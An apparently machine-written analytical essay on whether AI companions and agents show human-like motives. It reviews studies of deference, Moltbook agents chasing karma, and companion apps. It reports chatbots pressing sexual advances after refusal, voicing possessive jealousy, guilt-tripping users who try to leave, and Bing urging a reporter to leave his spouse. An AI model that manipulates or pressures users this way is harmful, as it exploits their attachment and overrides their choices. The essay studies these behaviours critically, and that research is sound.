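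The experiment showed no sign of homophily, but the kind it tested for was the least likely to appear. The agents were hiring for jobs such as diagnosing a software fault, so the experiment measured what research on humans calls task attraction. Someone hiring an accountant doesn't mind whether the accountant shares their taste in films, though they might mind with a romantic partner. The focus on work may also explain why no agent picked the agreeable candidate in 375 trials, even though other models rated warm people highest as potential friends.

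Two sentences about being organised changed whom an agent recruited, so role-play did affect the choice. The agents also showed a kind of bias, because they treated personality as a sign of ability even though the prompt said that ability was equal. But they had been asked to choose a partner and had nothing to gain or lose by the choice, so the results could not have shown a motive. All the agents ran on one model, and a different one might choose differently.

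### An experiment with a user's photograph and salary

A researcher could measure whether a companion would treat the unemployed man worse than a rich or handsome one by inventing a user. He would write to his companion about a quarrel with his brother, then ask for help with a birthday toast. His profile would contain either an ordinary photograph or the same photograph with a beauty filter, and an income of either £16,000 or £120,000. This gives four versions of the same man, who all send the same messages.

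The man's request must be one where income is irrelevant. If he asked for ideas for a weekend away, suggesting a cheaper hotel when his salary was lower would be sensible advice. Keeping his messages identical rules out the effect of handsome men writing differently, but it makes the conversation slightly stilted, since he can't react to what the companion says. Another model could play him more naturally, as long as its instructions left out which photograph and salary the companion had seen.

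The researcher would then remove any mention of looks or money from the replies, and people who don't know which version they are reading would rate them for warmth. A companion might speak equally warmly to every man and still write a better toast for the rich one, so the raters could also measure effort by comparing the toasts in pairs, much as Zhou and Ackerman's judges compared essays written for preferred and less preferred outcomes.

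The number of conversations depends on the size of the difference that she wants to detect. For a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a standard approximation for the number needed in each group is:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. For a small difference of 0.2, she would need about 392 conversations in each group. The conversations should involve many different faces and requests, because 392 conversations about one selfie would mostly show how the companion responds to that selfie.

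She would also have to repeat the experiment with different character descriptions, since a gap between rich and poor users could have several causes.

| Where the rich or handsome user gets better treatment | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only when the prompt describes a gold-digger or a snob | Role-play that the operator asked for |
| With any girlfriend character, but not with a tutor | Role-play that the model inferred from the word "girlfriend" |
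| In judgements of his honesty or talent, but not in warmth or effort | Bias |
| With every character, even after an instruction to treat users equally | Possibly a functional motive |

The last result would need a further test, because a bias could also persist when the companion's character changes. The researcher could give the companion a fixed number of messages to divide among several users, and score it on how many of them finish a language course. If it kept messaging the rich user after he had finished, instead of helping people who still needed it, it would be giving up some of its assigned goal for his company. She would then need to check that it wasn't just responding to something useful about him, such as a habit of buying upgrades.

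A companion could also be warmer to a plain man on £16,000 than to a handsome one on £120,000, because post-training rewards sympathy and commercial models already judge people's faces generously. The plain man's looks and income would still affect how his companion treated him.

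## Status: whether models defer, compete and signal

Suppose the unemployed man asks his companion whether he owes tax on his redundancy pay, and it answers as confidently as a senior accountant would. If a person answered him that way, he could reasonably infer that they had studied tax. Whether he can infer the same about his companion depends on what makes a display of status believable.

### When a display is worth believing

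The economist Michael Spence worked out the main idea for job applicants in 1973. Employers can't see who is able, but they can infer it from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find degrees easier to earn. Two years later, the biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that animals advertise in a similar way. A peacock's long tail is a burden that only a healthy male can carry. Many biologists doubted this until 1990, when Alan Grafen showed with a mathematical model that such signals could evolve and stay honest.

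These accounts all depend on a difference in cost. A signal separates those who have a quality from those who lack it when:

cost to those who have it < benefit of being believed < cost to those who lack it

Suppose an accounting certificate brings 10 units of extra pay, and the effort of earning it is equivalent to losing 4 units for a competent person and 15 for an incompetent one. The competent person gains 6 by getting the certificate and the incompetent one would lose 5, so only competent people get it and employers are right to trust it. If someone then sells the exam answers and the incompetent person's effort falls to 8, he gains 2 by getting a certificate too. Employers can no longer use it to tell who is competent, so they stop paying extra for it. An expensive watch can signal wealth in the same way, because the same price is a bigger sacrifice for a poor buyer.

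Expert prose used to be fairly good evidence of competence, because it took years of study to write like an accountant. A language model can write that way without the study, and it does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether the sentence is right or wrong. If a paragraph costs a tenth of a penny either way and being believed is worth £10, competent and incompetent models will both produce it, so a user should give an expert tone no weight. Users should be similarly cautious about signs of devotion, because a companion can talk to thousands of people at once and gives up nothing by listening to one of them for three hours, whereas a friend would give up an evening.

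Work that is hard to produce but easy to check could still serve as a costly signal. Suppose a program must pass tests that the model hasn't seen, and each attempt costs 2 pence. A competent model that succeeds half the time spends an average of 4 pence per working program, while a weak one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts spends £20. If a working program earns £1, only the competent model would make a profit.

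A guarantee could also serve as a credible signal. If an operator promises to pay £100 whenever its model gives wrong tax advice, the promise costs an average of £1 per answer if the model errs 1 per cent of the time and £30 if it errs 30 per cent of the time. If the operator gains £10 per answer from being believed, it can afford the promise only with the more accurate model. But the operator pays, so the guarantee is evidence of the company's confidence in its model, not of any wish in the model to impress.

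One language model therefore has little reason to believe another's claim to be an expert. It might defer anyway, because it learned from the writing of people who often defer to titles.

### Senior experts and junior trainees

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, adapted a 1972 experiment by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues. Berger's team paired enlisted men from the Air Force and asked them to judge whether a pattern contained more black or more white. Some of the men believed that their partner was an officer. After seeing the partner's answer, each man could keep his own or change it. The men's beliefs about rank affected how readily they deferred, although rank has nothing to do with judging patterns.

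In Barkett's version, two language models read the same film review and each rated it from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each model then read a description of its partner, saw both ratings and gave a final rating. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. In some trials the prompts made one model a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". Barkett paired OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano with a copy of itself and with the older, weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

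| Partner of GPT-4.1-nano | Role given to GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-nano defers | Partner defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of itself | Senior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Another copy of itself | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Each row of results covers about 500 trials, although the thesis's methods chapter gives 50.

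Barkett concludes that ability matters more than assigned status. On this reading, the weaker model defers in about 78 per cent of trials because it detects, to some extent, that its partner is more likely to be right. The stronger model's deference falls to 37 per cent when it is given the senior role. When the roles contradict ability, both models disregard them and defer about 75 per cent of the time.

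The figures fit a simpler explanation than that the models were weighing each other's ability. The prompts printed in the thesis never name the partner's model, so GPT-3.5-turbo had little more than a number to judge its partner by. If GPT-4.1-nano had been weighing ability, it should not have deferred to a weaker partner, but it did so in about 76 per cent of trials when the roles were equal or absent. GPT-3.5-turbo probably ignored the roles, since its rate of deference stayed between 74 and 78 per cent throughout. GPT-4.1-nano deferred much less when its prompt made it senior, whichever partner it had.

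The high rates in the mixed pairs may be due to more frequent disagreement rather than ability. A model can only move towards its partner's rating if the two ratings differ, and two copies of the same model will often agree. If they agree in 40 trials out of 100, even a model that always deferred would score only 60 per cent. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1-nano presumably disagreed more often, which would give both models more chances to defer. Recounting only the trials in which the first ratings differed would show how much of the gap remains.

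The roles affected GPT-4.1-nano, since two identical copies ended up 35 percentage points apart. But in a pilot study that described the partners' credentials and expertise without ranking them, the gap was only 6 points, which could be chance. The large gap appeared once the prompts stated whose judgement took precedence. Barkett takes this to mean that the models were following instructions about authority rather than responding to social cues. That seems right, since an employee who uses a colleague's figures because her manager told her to isn't showing that she admires him.

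The experiment also couldn't test whether models share the stranger human habit of deferring to rank where rank is irrelevant. Barkett's senior model was supposedly an expert in judging the tone of reviews, so a junior model had a good reason to defer to it. A companion might likewise defer much more to a user if its system prompt says his judgement comes first than if he merely mentions his doctorate.

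The thesis is about whether models pursue and compete for status, but the experiment gave them no way to do either. Barkett assigned the roles, neither model could win or lose one, and each trial used fresh copies with no memory of earlier trials.

### Posting more after a popular post

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, gave models something closer to a rank, a public score called karma. The site works like Reddit, except that the accounts belong to agents and people are only supposed to watch. Agents post, comment and vote on one another's contributions, and the votes feed into the score.

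Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,335 agents during the site's first month. They found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated how much of its posting came afterwards:

share after the peak = posts after the most upvoted post / all posts

The share was about 60 per cent for agents with the highest karma and about 35 per cent for those with a karma of around 5. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents, like people, respond strongly to social rewards.

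They also compared posts with the agents' profile descriptions, using a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. Among 9,214 agents with a long enough profile and at least three posts, average similarity fell from 0.345 before each agent's most popular post to 0.256 after it, with declines for 71 per cent of the agents. For example, an agent that described itself as a gardening assistant might have written less about gardens after its post about consciousness became popular.

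It would be natural to compare these agents to a performer who finds an audience and starts playing to it. But Feng and colleagues don't say what share of posts would follow the peak if upvotes had no effect. If an agent writes *n* posts and each is equally likely to be the most popular, the expected share is:

(*n* − 1) / 2*n*

That is 33 per cent for an agent with three posts and 49.5 per cent for one with a hundred. Feng and colleagues note that the agents with very low karma had posted little, so some of the difference between 35 and 60 per cent may result from the number of posts alone.

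The popular agents' 60 per cent is still more than this formula allows, but the site changed during the month. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) recovered 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files. An owner typically runs an agent with OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on its own, and installs Moltbook as an add-on. The agent then regularly downloads a checklist from the site and carries it out.

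On 5 February, Moltbook shortened the interval between agents' checks from four hours to thirty minutes. The number of posts then grew so fast that the proportion receiving any comment fell from 90.1 to 32.0 per cent. An agent's best-received post was therefore more likely to date from the early days, when fewer posts competed for attention, and the new schedule gave the agent more chances to post afterwards. A high share of its posts could easily come after its best-received one even if upvotes had no effect on its posting.

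The site also filled up with automated messages that created units of a cryptocurrency token. Feng and colleagues report that these made up 57.2 per cent of all posts in their data and 96 per cent of posts on 9 February. Each message is a line of code that does not resemble any agent's profile. If the analysis counted these messages, an agent that had a popular post on 2 February and created tokens a week later would appear to post more after its success and to abandon its persona.

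The agents drifted from their profiles over time whether or not they had a popular post. Among those active for at least a week, the average similarity between their profiles and everything they had written so far fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. The profiles had little influence to begin with, since only 5.83 per cent of posts passed a similarity threshold that 5 per cent of randomly matched posts and profiles would pass.

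### Whether they wrote more of what was popular

An agent that cared about its score would do more than post often. It would notice which posts did well and write more like them. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested this directly. They divided each agent's history into blocks of, for example, ten posts and picked out the most and least popular 30 per cent of each block. They then measured whether the next block moved towards the popular posts and away from the unpopular ones:

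net progress = reduction in distance from popular posts + increase in distance from unpopular posts

If an agent's jokes do well and its philosophy is ignored, a positive score means it then told more jokes or wrote less philosophy. Li and colleagues repeated the calculation after shuffling the votes among the posts in each block, to see what scores chance alone would produce. The real and shuffled scores almost completely overlapped and were centred on zero. The same was true when they compared the wording of posts instead of their meaning. Agents' writing also didn't become more like a post after they commented on it.

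This is stronger evidence than the share of posts after a peak, because shuffling the votes leaves the posts in the same order, so changes in the schedule or in trends on the site would affect both the real and the shuffled scores. But a few agents could have learned from their votes even if the average was near zero. The test also required enough posts to fill two blocks, so it couldn't cover agents that posted only a few times.

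Agents may have had little to learn from upvotes or karma. Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over forty days and found that 53.9 per cent of posts and 97.3 per cent of comments received no upvotes. A post's upvotes had almost no relation to its length (a correlation of 0.063) or to whether it included a link (0.018). They conclude that votes are hardly any guide to quality, but length and links are poor measures of quality, since a short post can be good. Their evidence on karma is stronger. The agent with the highest score, about 235,000, had written four posts, and karma was almost unrelated to how active an agent was (a correlation of 0.050), so an agent that wanted more karma would have had trouble working out how to get it.

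### Neither admirers nor rivals

Among humans, prestige involves an exchange in which admirers seek out a skilled person and keep coming back. There is little sign of this on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 3.3 per cent of reply links between agents ran in both directions. They cite 22 per cent for follower relationships on Twitter and 30 to 60 per cent for interactions in other human communities. In 91.4 per cent of threads with comments, the original poster never joined the discussion, which would be unusual for someone worried about their reputation.

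The 3.3 per cent figure may be somewhat too low, because the site's interface made it hard to collect replies buried deep in a thread. The figure also dates from after the site had grown enormous. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, examined the site's first three and a half days, when it had 6,159 active agents, and found that 19.7 per cent of reply links were mutual. But even then, 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply.

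Posts by popular agents, those with more than 1,000 karma, got a response 95.8 per cent of the time, compared with about half of all posts. This could reflect deference to a high score or the site's layout, since the site ranks posts by score and agents mostly respond to what appears in front of them. Li and colleagues also ranked agents for each day by the replies they received, giving more weight to replies from influential agents. The top agents changed from day to day, and no lasting elite formed.

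If agents were competing for dominance, they would probably threaten and contradict one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program trained on human debates to classify replies, and it labelled only 0.01 per cent as disagreement. Feng and colleagues used a language model to look for hostility and found much less in agents' comments than in people's comments on Reddit. Most hostile comments got no reply. However, Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled 17.3 per cent of posts and comments as manipulative, a category that includes demands for obedience, flattery and appeals to fear. This figure is rough because they assigned the labels by similarity to a smaller set of hand-checked posts. Some agents apparently demanded obedience, but hardly any others submitted to them or challenged them.

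Some of the boasting was advertising. One of the most common messages in Holtz's data, with 2,050 identical copies, began "the president has arrived!" and promoted a joke cryptocurrency. The message openly claims high rank, but copying it takes no effort, so it fails Spence's condition completely. Exact duplicates made up 34.1 per cent of all the messages Holtz collected.

### Checklists and owners

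Moltbook's instructions make it hard to infer agents' motives from what they did or didn't do. The instructions encouraged agents to take part and to "be the friend who shows up", so an agent that kept commenting may only have been following its checklist. But until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for checking replies to an agent's own posts. An agent that never returned to its thread may have been indifferent to what others thought, or it may not have been told to look.

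Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents follow the steps on their checklist and ignore advice given elsewhere. In early March, agents got a new checklist with an instruction not to post just because time had passed, and posts per day fell by 48 per cent. Another instruction was to upvote anything they enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote then rose from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent, but the share of posts with one fell slightly. The checklist also made answering replies the first priority, but authors took part in 12.7 per cent of threads afterwards, down from 13.1 per cent.

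These results only partly support the argument. The researchers had just four days of data after the change, and the drop in posting followed a surge that had begun a few days earlier. But the results are enough to show that we can't assume upvotes and posting rates reflect respect or ambition.

Agents also have human owners, who can write an agent's character, tell it what to promote or dictate a post. A study by Ning Li, cited by Feng and colleagues, used the timing of activity to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour and found that people had started many of the site's viral episodes. If an owner saw his agent's post collect thousands of upvotes and told it to write ten more, the agent's record would show a burst of posting after a reward, but it was the owner who responded to the reward. The owners of popular agents have the most reason to do this, and Feng and colleagues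 found the largest shares after the peak among popular agents.

It is unclear how an upvote would influence an agent without its owner's help. Votes on Moltbook don't retrain the underlying model, so an agent can respond to them only if it reads its score or keeps notes about it. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no lasting memory between sessions, while Li and colleagues list memory as one of the site's distinguishing features. Both descriptions may be true of different agents, since owners can set them up differently.

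### Reward and rank

The studies of Moltbook conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Feng and colleagues measured when agents posted and how far they strayed from their profiles, while Li and colleagues measured whether agents moved towards what was popular. An agent can post more after a success and stray from its profile without repeating what succeeded. But if upvotes were driving the change, we would expect agents to move at least slightly towards the popular posts. The schedule, the token messages and the owners are probably the better explanation, because they can account for the findings in *MoltNet* even if agents don't move that way.

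An experiment could settle whether upvotes change how agents post. In 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave random comments on a website used by people a single upvote and found that it made further upvotes 32 per cent more likely. A researcher could run a private copy of Moltbook with no human owners, give every agent the same checklist and assign upvotes at random. If agents that received more upvotes then posted more, or wrote more posts like the upvoted ones, the upvotes must have caused the change.

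Even that would show only that agents respond to reward. A person may write more restaurant reviews after getting praise from readers without wanting to outrank other reviewers. To test for a desire for rank, the researcher could have agents answer factual questions on a site where a popular wrong answer earns more karma than an unpopular right one. She would vary the characters the agents play and tell them that only accuracy counts. An agent that kept giving up accuracy for karma in every role would have a functional motive to raise its score. She would then have to hide the score from everyone but the agent. If the agent stopped giving up accuracy to raise it, it probably wanted standing among others and not just a higher number, though it might want standing only as a means to something else.

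So far, the evidence for deference is good but narrow, since it comes mainly from one small model that was prompted with whose judgement to prefer. The evidence that agents respond to upvotes is weak, and the best-controlled test found no effect on what they wrote. Nobody has shown that a language model wants rank. But Barkett's models couldn't compete for the senior role, and Moltbook's agents were working through a checklist for a score that had little relation to what they did. A companion can track one user's approval from message to message, so if it didn't seek status on a site like Moltbook, that would be little reassurance about how it treats its user.

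## Jealousy, sexual pursuit and guilt in companion products

Suppose the unemployed man tells his companion that he will spend the evening with a female former colleague, preparing for a job interview. The companion replies that it hates the thought of the two of them together and asks him to stay in. Users of real products have posted many replies like this. The reply could come from the human writing the model trained on, the operator's instructions, tuning that rewards long sessions, or the man himself, who may have spent weeks asking the companion whether it missed him. His sceptical friend would therefore be wrong to take it as proof that the companion learned jealousy from people.

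### Telling the sources apart

Knox and colleagues list eight causes that could give AI companions harmful traits. They link all eight to what they call high attachment anxiety, which covers neediness, emotional manipulation and hostility when a user spends time with other people. The links are untested hypotheses, but they help sort the possible causes.

Five of the causes correspond to the four sources above: jealous training text, tuning for engagement, commercial pressure to do that tuning, designers who write insecurity into a character to make it believable, and users who choose a controlling partner. The makers of the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce explicitly tuned it for engagement. The other three causes are the digital nature of companions, short design cycles and the lack of settled norms for relationships with machines. These could make a possessive companion harder to get away from,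 or prevent anyone from noticing the problem before release, but they wouldn't make it possessive.

With full access to a product, a researcher could test each source by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible source | What the researcher changes | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own prompting | Opens a new account and sends neutral messages | The behaviour disappears |
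| The operator's instructions | Deletes the relevant lines and keeps the same model | The behaviour disappears |
| Tuning for engagement | Compares the model before and after training on customers' behaviour | The behaviour appears or becomes more common after the training |
| Human writing | Removes the other three sources, then trains a second model without stories of jealous lovers | The first model still shows the behaviour and the second doesn't |

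Human writing contributes to nearly every case, because an instruction to be jealous works only on a model that has learned what jealous people say. Since it is almost always present, it doesn't explain why a particular companion acts this way. The sceptical friend's claim is interesting only if human writing is enough to produce the behaviour by itself, without the operator, the tuning or the user encouraging it.

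Users can do the first check themselves. The second requires the prompt, which companies usually keep private, and the last two require the company's cooperation. For most recorded cases we therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as who started the exchange, what the company stood to gain and whether similar products behave differently.

### Unwanted sexual advances

The largest early record of harmful behaviour by AI companions comes from r/replika, a Reddit forum for Replika users. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) downloaded six years of the forum's posts, up to March 2023, and extracted the text from screenshots of conversations, which gave them 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users. Two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand, sorting harmful behaviour into thirteen kinds, and OpenAI's GPT-4o coded the rest. GPT-4o's agreement with the researchers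 on the hand-coded excerpts was acceptable but not excellent (0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

About 29 per cent of the excerpts contained something harmful. The largest category was harassment and violence, with 3,539 instances, or 34.3 per cent of the total. Nearly half of these (1,678) were sexual misconduct, including advances that continued after the user objected. Another 1,036 involved antisocial acts, such as proposing to rob a bank for fun, and 825 involved physical aggression in text, such as describing or approving of a slap.

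We can't estimate from these figures how often Replika harassed people, because users choose which conversations to post and are more likely to post a shocking one. The data also end within four months of ChatGPT's release, so most of the screenshots probably come from much weaker models than companions use now.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish harm that the chatbot starts from harm that the user starts, which helps with the first check. Users prompted some of the violence themselves. In one popular challenge on the forum, people handed their companions imaginary guns or knives to see what would happen. The sexual advances are harder to explain this way, because some users who complained thought of Replika as a friend and had told it plainly that they weren't interested.

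Replika's developer may have unintentionally contributed to this behaviour. Erotic role-play was one of the app's most popular features, and at first only paying adults could use it. If the company tuned its model to flirt with subscribers, the model could easily have started flirting with other users too. It could also have learned the behaviour from human writing, since a great deal of fiction treats a refusal as the start of a seduction. After the complaints, the company shut the feature down in early 2023, then restored it for selected users a month later. The company could evidently control the behaviour, but this doesn't show what caused it, because a filter blocks sexual advances whatever their cause.

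The source is much clearer for Ani, an animated girlfriend that Elon Musk's company xAI added to its Grok chatbot in July 2025. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website exposed the instructions for several characters, including Ani. A copy that a third party posted as *xAI Ani System Prompt* describes the character as "always a little horny" and tells the model to be explicit and to "initiate most of the time". MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quoted much the same wording when Ani launched, which makes the copy more credible. xAI may have changed the prompt since. But if a user of that version complained that Ani wouldn't stop making advances, these instructions would be enough to explain it without a theory about human nature.

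Other pressures at xAI pushed in the same direction. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini*, cites a Washington Post report that employees reviewed users' sexual conversations with Grok and worked to train it on them. enikos.gr's *Grok*, a Greek account of the Post's investigation, adds that at every meeting Musk promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to the chatbot. Common Sense Media's (2026) assessment of Grok's risks for young people found that the app sent push notifications to continue sexual scenarios and rewarded regular use with special clothing for the characters. Users also asked for sexual content, and Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, cites a report that such uses make up "well over half" of Grok's traffic.

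The meetings alone don't show that xAI tuned Ani to maximise time spent, because a manager can track that figure without anyone using it as a training reward. To find out whether training had made the character pushier than its prompt required, xAI would have to run the same prompt on the model from before and after that training. The comparison would be worth running on ordinary conversations too, because in *emergent misalignment* research, narrow training changed a model's behaviour on other subjects.

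### Jealousy and imaginary affairs

Zhang and colleagues don't count jealousy separately. They mention it under manipulation (365 instances), as a way Replika made users feel guilty for talking about people in their lives. They put other possessive replies under control (639 instances). One user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it. Knox and colleagues also cite a forum thread in which a user's Replika repeatedly said he would prefer the user not to date anyone else.

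Disregard, with 1,358 instances, was more common than manipulation and control combined. When a user wrote that their daughter had been bullied, for example, Replika remarked that it was Monday and time to get back to work. This seems more likely to come from a weak model losing track of the conversation than from callousness. Some of what looks like human vice in these screenshots is probably the result of poor software.

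The taxonomy also includes 314 instances of infidelity, in which Replika confessed to a crush on somebody or claimed to have had sex with other people. One hurt user wrote that their companion had cheated "and she liked it". Of the behaviors in the taxonomy, infidelity is the best candidate for a trait that came from human writing, because human stories about couples are full of affairs and a company has little to gain from a companion that hurts a subscriber this way. Replika also begged for a necklace from its in-app shop, but a company can profit from that behavior.

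The user's own prompting could still explain many of the confessions. "Have you been seeing someone else?" is a leading question, and a model that tends to agree with users may answer yes because that continues the scene. A researcher could test this by opening a few hundred new accounts, asking half of the companions this question and asking the others what they did today. If only the first group confessed, that would suggest the confessions come mostly from users' leading questions.

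Ani's jealousy is easier to trace because it is written into the posted prompt. The character is "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", shouts expletives when she feels that way, and expects the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" in a relationship described as codependent. Whoever wrote the prompt did not give her a preference for rich or handsome users. She is supposed to like people with nerdy passions and dislike those who are arrogant or judgemental. If the unemployed man chose Ani, she might well swear at him over the former colleague, but nothing in her instructions would make her look down on him for being out of work.

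A second xAI companion, a man called Valentine, seems to have reacted differently to a rival. In *I fell for an AI—and then it rejected me*, Smith describes flirting with Valentine while his own husband was away. Valentine asked about the husband and suggested ways all three of them could enjoy themselves. If any romantic character built on Grok would become jealous without being instructed to, Valentine should have been jealous too. But this is one man's account, and the model could have been instructed to be relaxed about husbands.

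Evidence of jealousy that no company asked for has to come from chatbots that their makers didn't design as lovers. The most famous case is from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose that he and his spouse didn't love each other, and that he was unhappy because he wasn't with the chatbot. Microsoft was trying to sell a search engine, so it is hard to believe that it had instructed the chatbot to say such things or rewarded it for doing so. The speech reads like something an obsessed lover says in a film. Roose's earlier questions may have helped to steer the chatbot there, but they can't explain everything it said. This case supports the sceptical friend better than anything from a companion app.

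A more recent case involves Claude, which Anthropic sells as a general-purpose assistant. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, questioned a customised Claude called Theodore, or Teddy. His human partner, a 44-year-old unemployed woman whom Tait calls Vera, pasted in the questions. Teddy described himself as "possessive, protective, devoted". He is supposedly a woodworker with a strong jaw and brown eyes that turn amber-gold in certain light.

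Anthropic is unlikely to have written any of this, so the most likely sources are Vera and human writing. Vera could have shaped the character without planning to, which would fit her account that she wasn't looking for a companion and that it "just kind of happened". If she responds warmly when Claude sounds protective and changes the subject when it sounds like an assistant, the conversation fills up with protective replies, and the model continues in the same style. The amber-gold eyes are a cliché of romantic fiction, whether they came from Vera or the model, and possessiveness is a trait of the same stock hero.

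To separate the two, Vera could start a fresh conversation without her customisations, be just as affectionate, and avoid any hint that she likes possessive men. If a possessive character still emerged, both for her and for other people who tried the same thing, human writing would be a much more likely cause. Even this test wouldn't be possible for some companions. Tait also interviewed Lani, the AI girlfriend of Rob, a software engineer who is both her user and her operator. He runs her on a platform he wrote himself, which uses several models at once.

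Like other self-reports from language models, Teddy's description of himself is also weak evidence of how he behaves. A better test of possessiveness would be how he replies when Vera mentions a weekend away with her human husband.

### Guilt when the user says goodbye

Screenshots and interviews show that a behaviour happens but not how often. There is better evidence on guilt. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises research, first released in August 2025, on how companion apps respond when someone tries to leave. De Freitas's team first looked at how real users end their chats. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that between 11 and 20 per cent of users said an explicit goodbye, depending on the data set, and that on some apps more than half did so after a long conversation.

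The researchers then tested six apps. In each new conversation, they exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent an ordinary farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies per app. Two people independently coded each reply for six kinds of manipulation, and their agreement was nearly perfect.

Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental health and wellbeing, produced none. Appeals to the chatbot's hurt feelings made up 21.1 per cent of the manipulative replies, or about 8 per cent of all replies from the other five apps. Hints that the user would miss something made up 15.5 per cent, or about 6 per cent of all replies from those apps.

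In a later experiment, 1,161 people talked for fifteen minutes to Jessie, a chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each person then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table shows the results and how often the apps used each tactic.

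| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average messages the person then sent | Intention to quit, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43 |
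| Grabs the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye | None | 0.23 | 46 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer than the neutral one did. Curiosity kept them there when the chatbot promised one more thing, while the pushier replies made some people angry enough to write back. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one reassured the pleading chatbot that it had "been more than enough". In another experiment, the promise of one more thing worked about equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

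The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of manipulation. The neutral reply wished people a calm and peaceful day, which ends a conversation, whereas several of the other replies invited an answer. A fairer comparison would include a harmless question like "Any plans for tonight?" in the neutral reply, which would probably have kept some people talking too.

The researchers' own messages are unlikely to have caused the manipulation, because the accounts or conversations were new and the goodbyes were bland. Other users may have had more influence. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked at random from the popular characters on the screen. Characters become popular because people like them, so an app full of clingy characters may mainly reflect what its users enjoy. Character.ai, for example, hosts one called "possessive boyfriend".

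The mixture of tactics in the table looks more like what a needy character in a story would say than the result of tuning for engagement, although the apps' makers certainly have a motive to tune for it. The two tactics the apps used most often were the two that kept people talking least. If a company had successfully tuned its chatbot to delay goodbyes, the chatbot should have promised one more thing much more often, since those promises produced almost four times as many messages as pleading and didn't make people want to quit.

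This argument has limits. The participants were new to Jessie, and guilt may work much better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. A company might also have tuned for total time in the app, which could make the character clingy in general without making it better at keeping users who say goodbye. And the researchers recorded only the first reply to each goodbye, so we can't tell whether a chatbot would have tried something else after guilt failed, as we would expect if it had a functional motive.

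### Whether human writing is enough by itself

Flourish is the best evidence against the claim that human writing alone is enough. If its true rate of manipulative replies were *r*, the probability of seeing none in 200 would be:

(1 − *r*)²⁰⁰

If Flourish's true rate of guilt and other manipulation in replies to goodbyes were 1.5 per cent, the chance of finding no cases in the sample would be about 5 per cent. Its rate is therefore probably below 1.5 per cent, while PolyBuzz's is around 59 per cent. Both apps presumably run on models that learned from a similar mass of human text. That shared training could explain why any of the apps can use guilt, but not why their rates differ so much. The researchers attribute the difference to the makers' different aims. That is plausible, but Flourish is only one app, and its model may have had different post-training from the others.

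A sceptic could reply that if the wellness company behind Flourish has to instruct its model not to beg, then models beg by default because of the human writing they learned from. The objection is reasonable, and neither the farewell study nor Ani's prompt can answer it, because both concern products that somebody had already designed. Answering it requires evidence of how a companion behaves when nobody has steered it toward or away from manipulation.

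An operator could measure this with four versions of one companion. All of them would have the same short prompt, which says only that the character is the user's girlfriend. Two would add a line saying that she is jealous, and two would run on a model that the operator had tuned on session length. The same invented user would tell each version about an evening with a colleague, several hundred times. The rates of jealous replies might look like this:

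| | Without the jealous line | With the jealous line |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning on session length | 3% | 55% |
| After tuning on session length | 12% | 70% |

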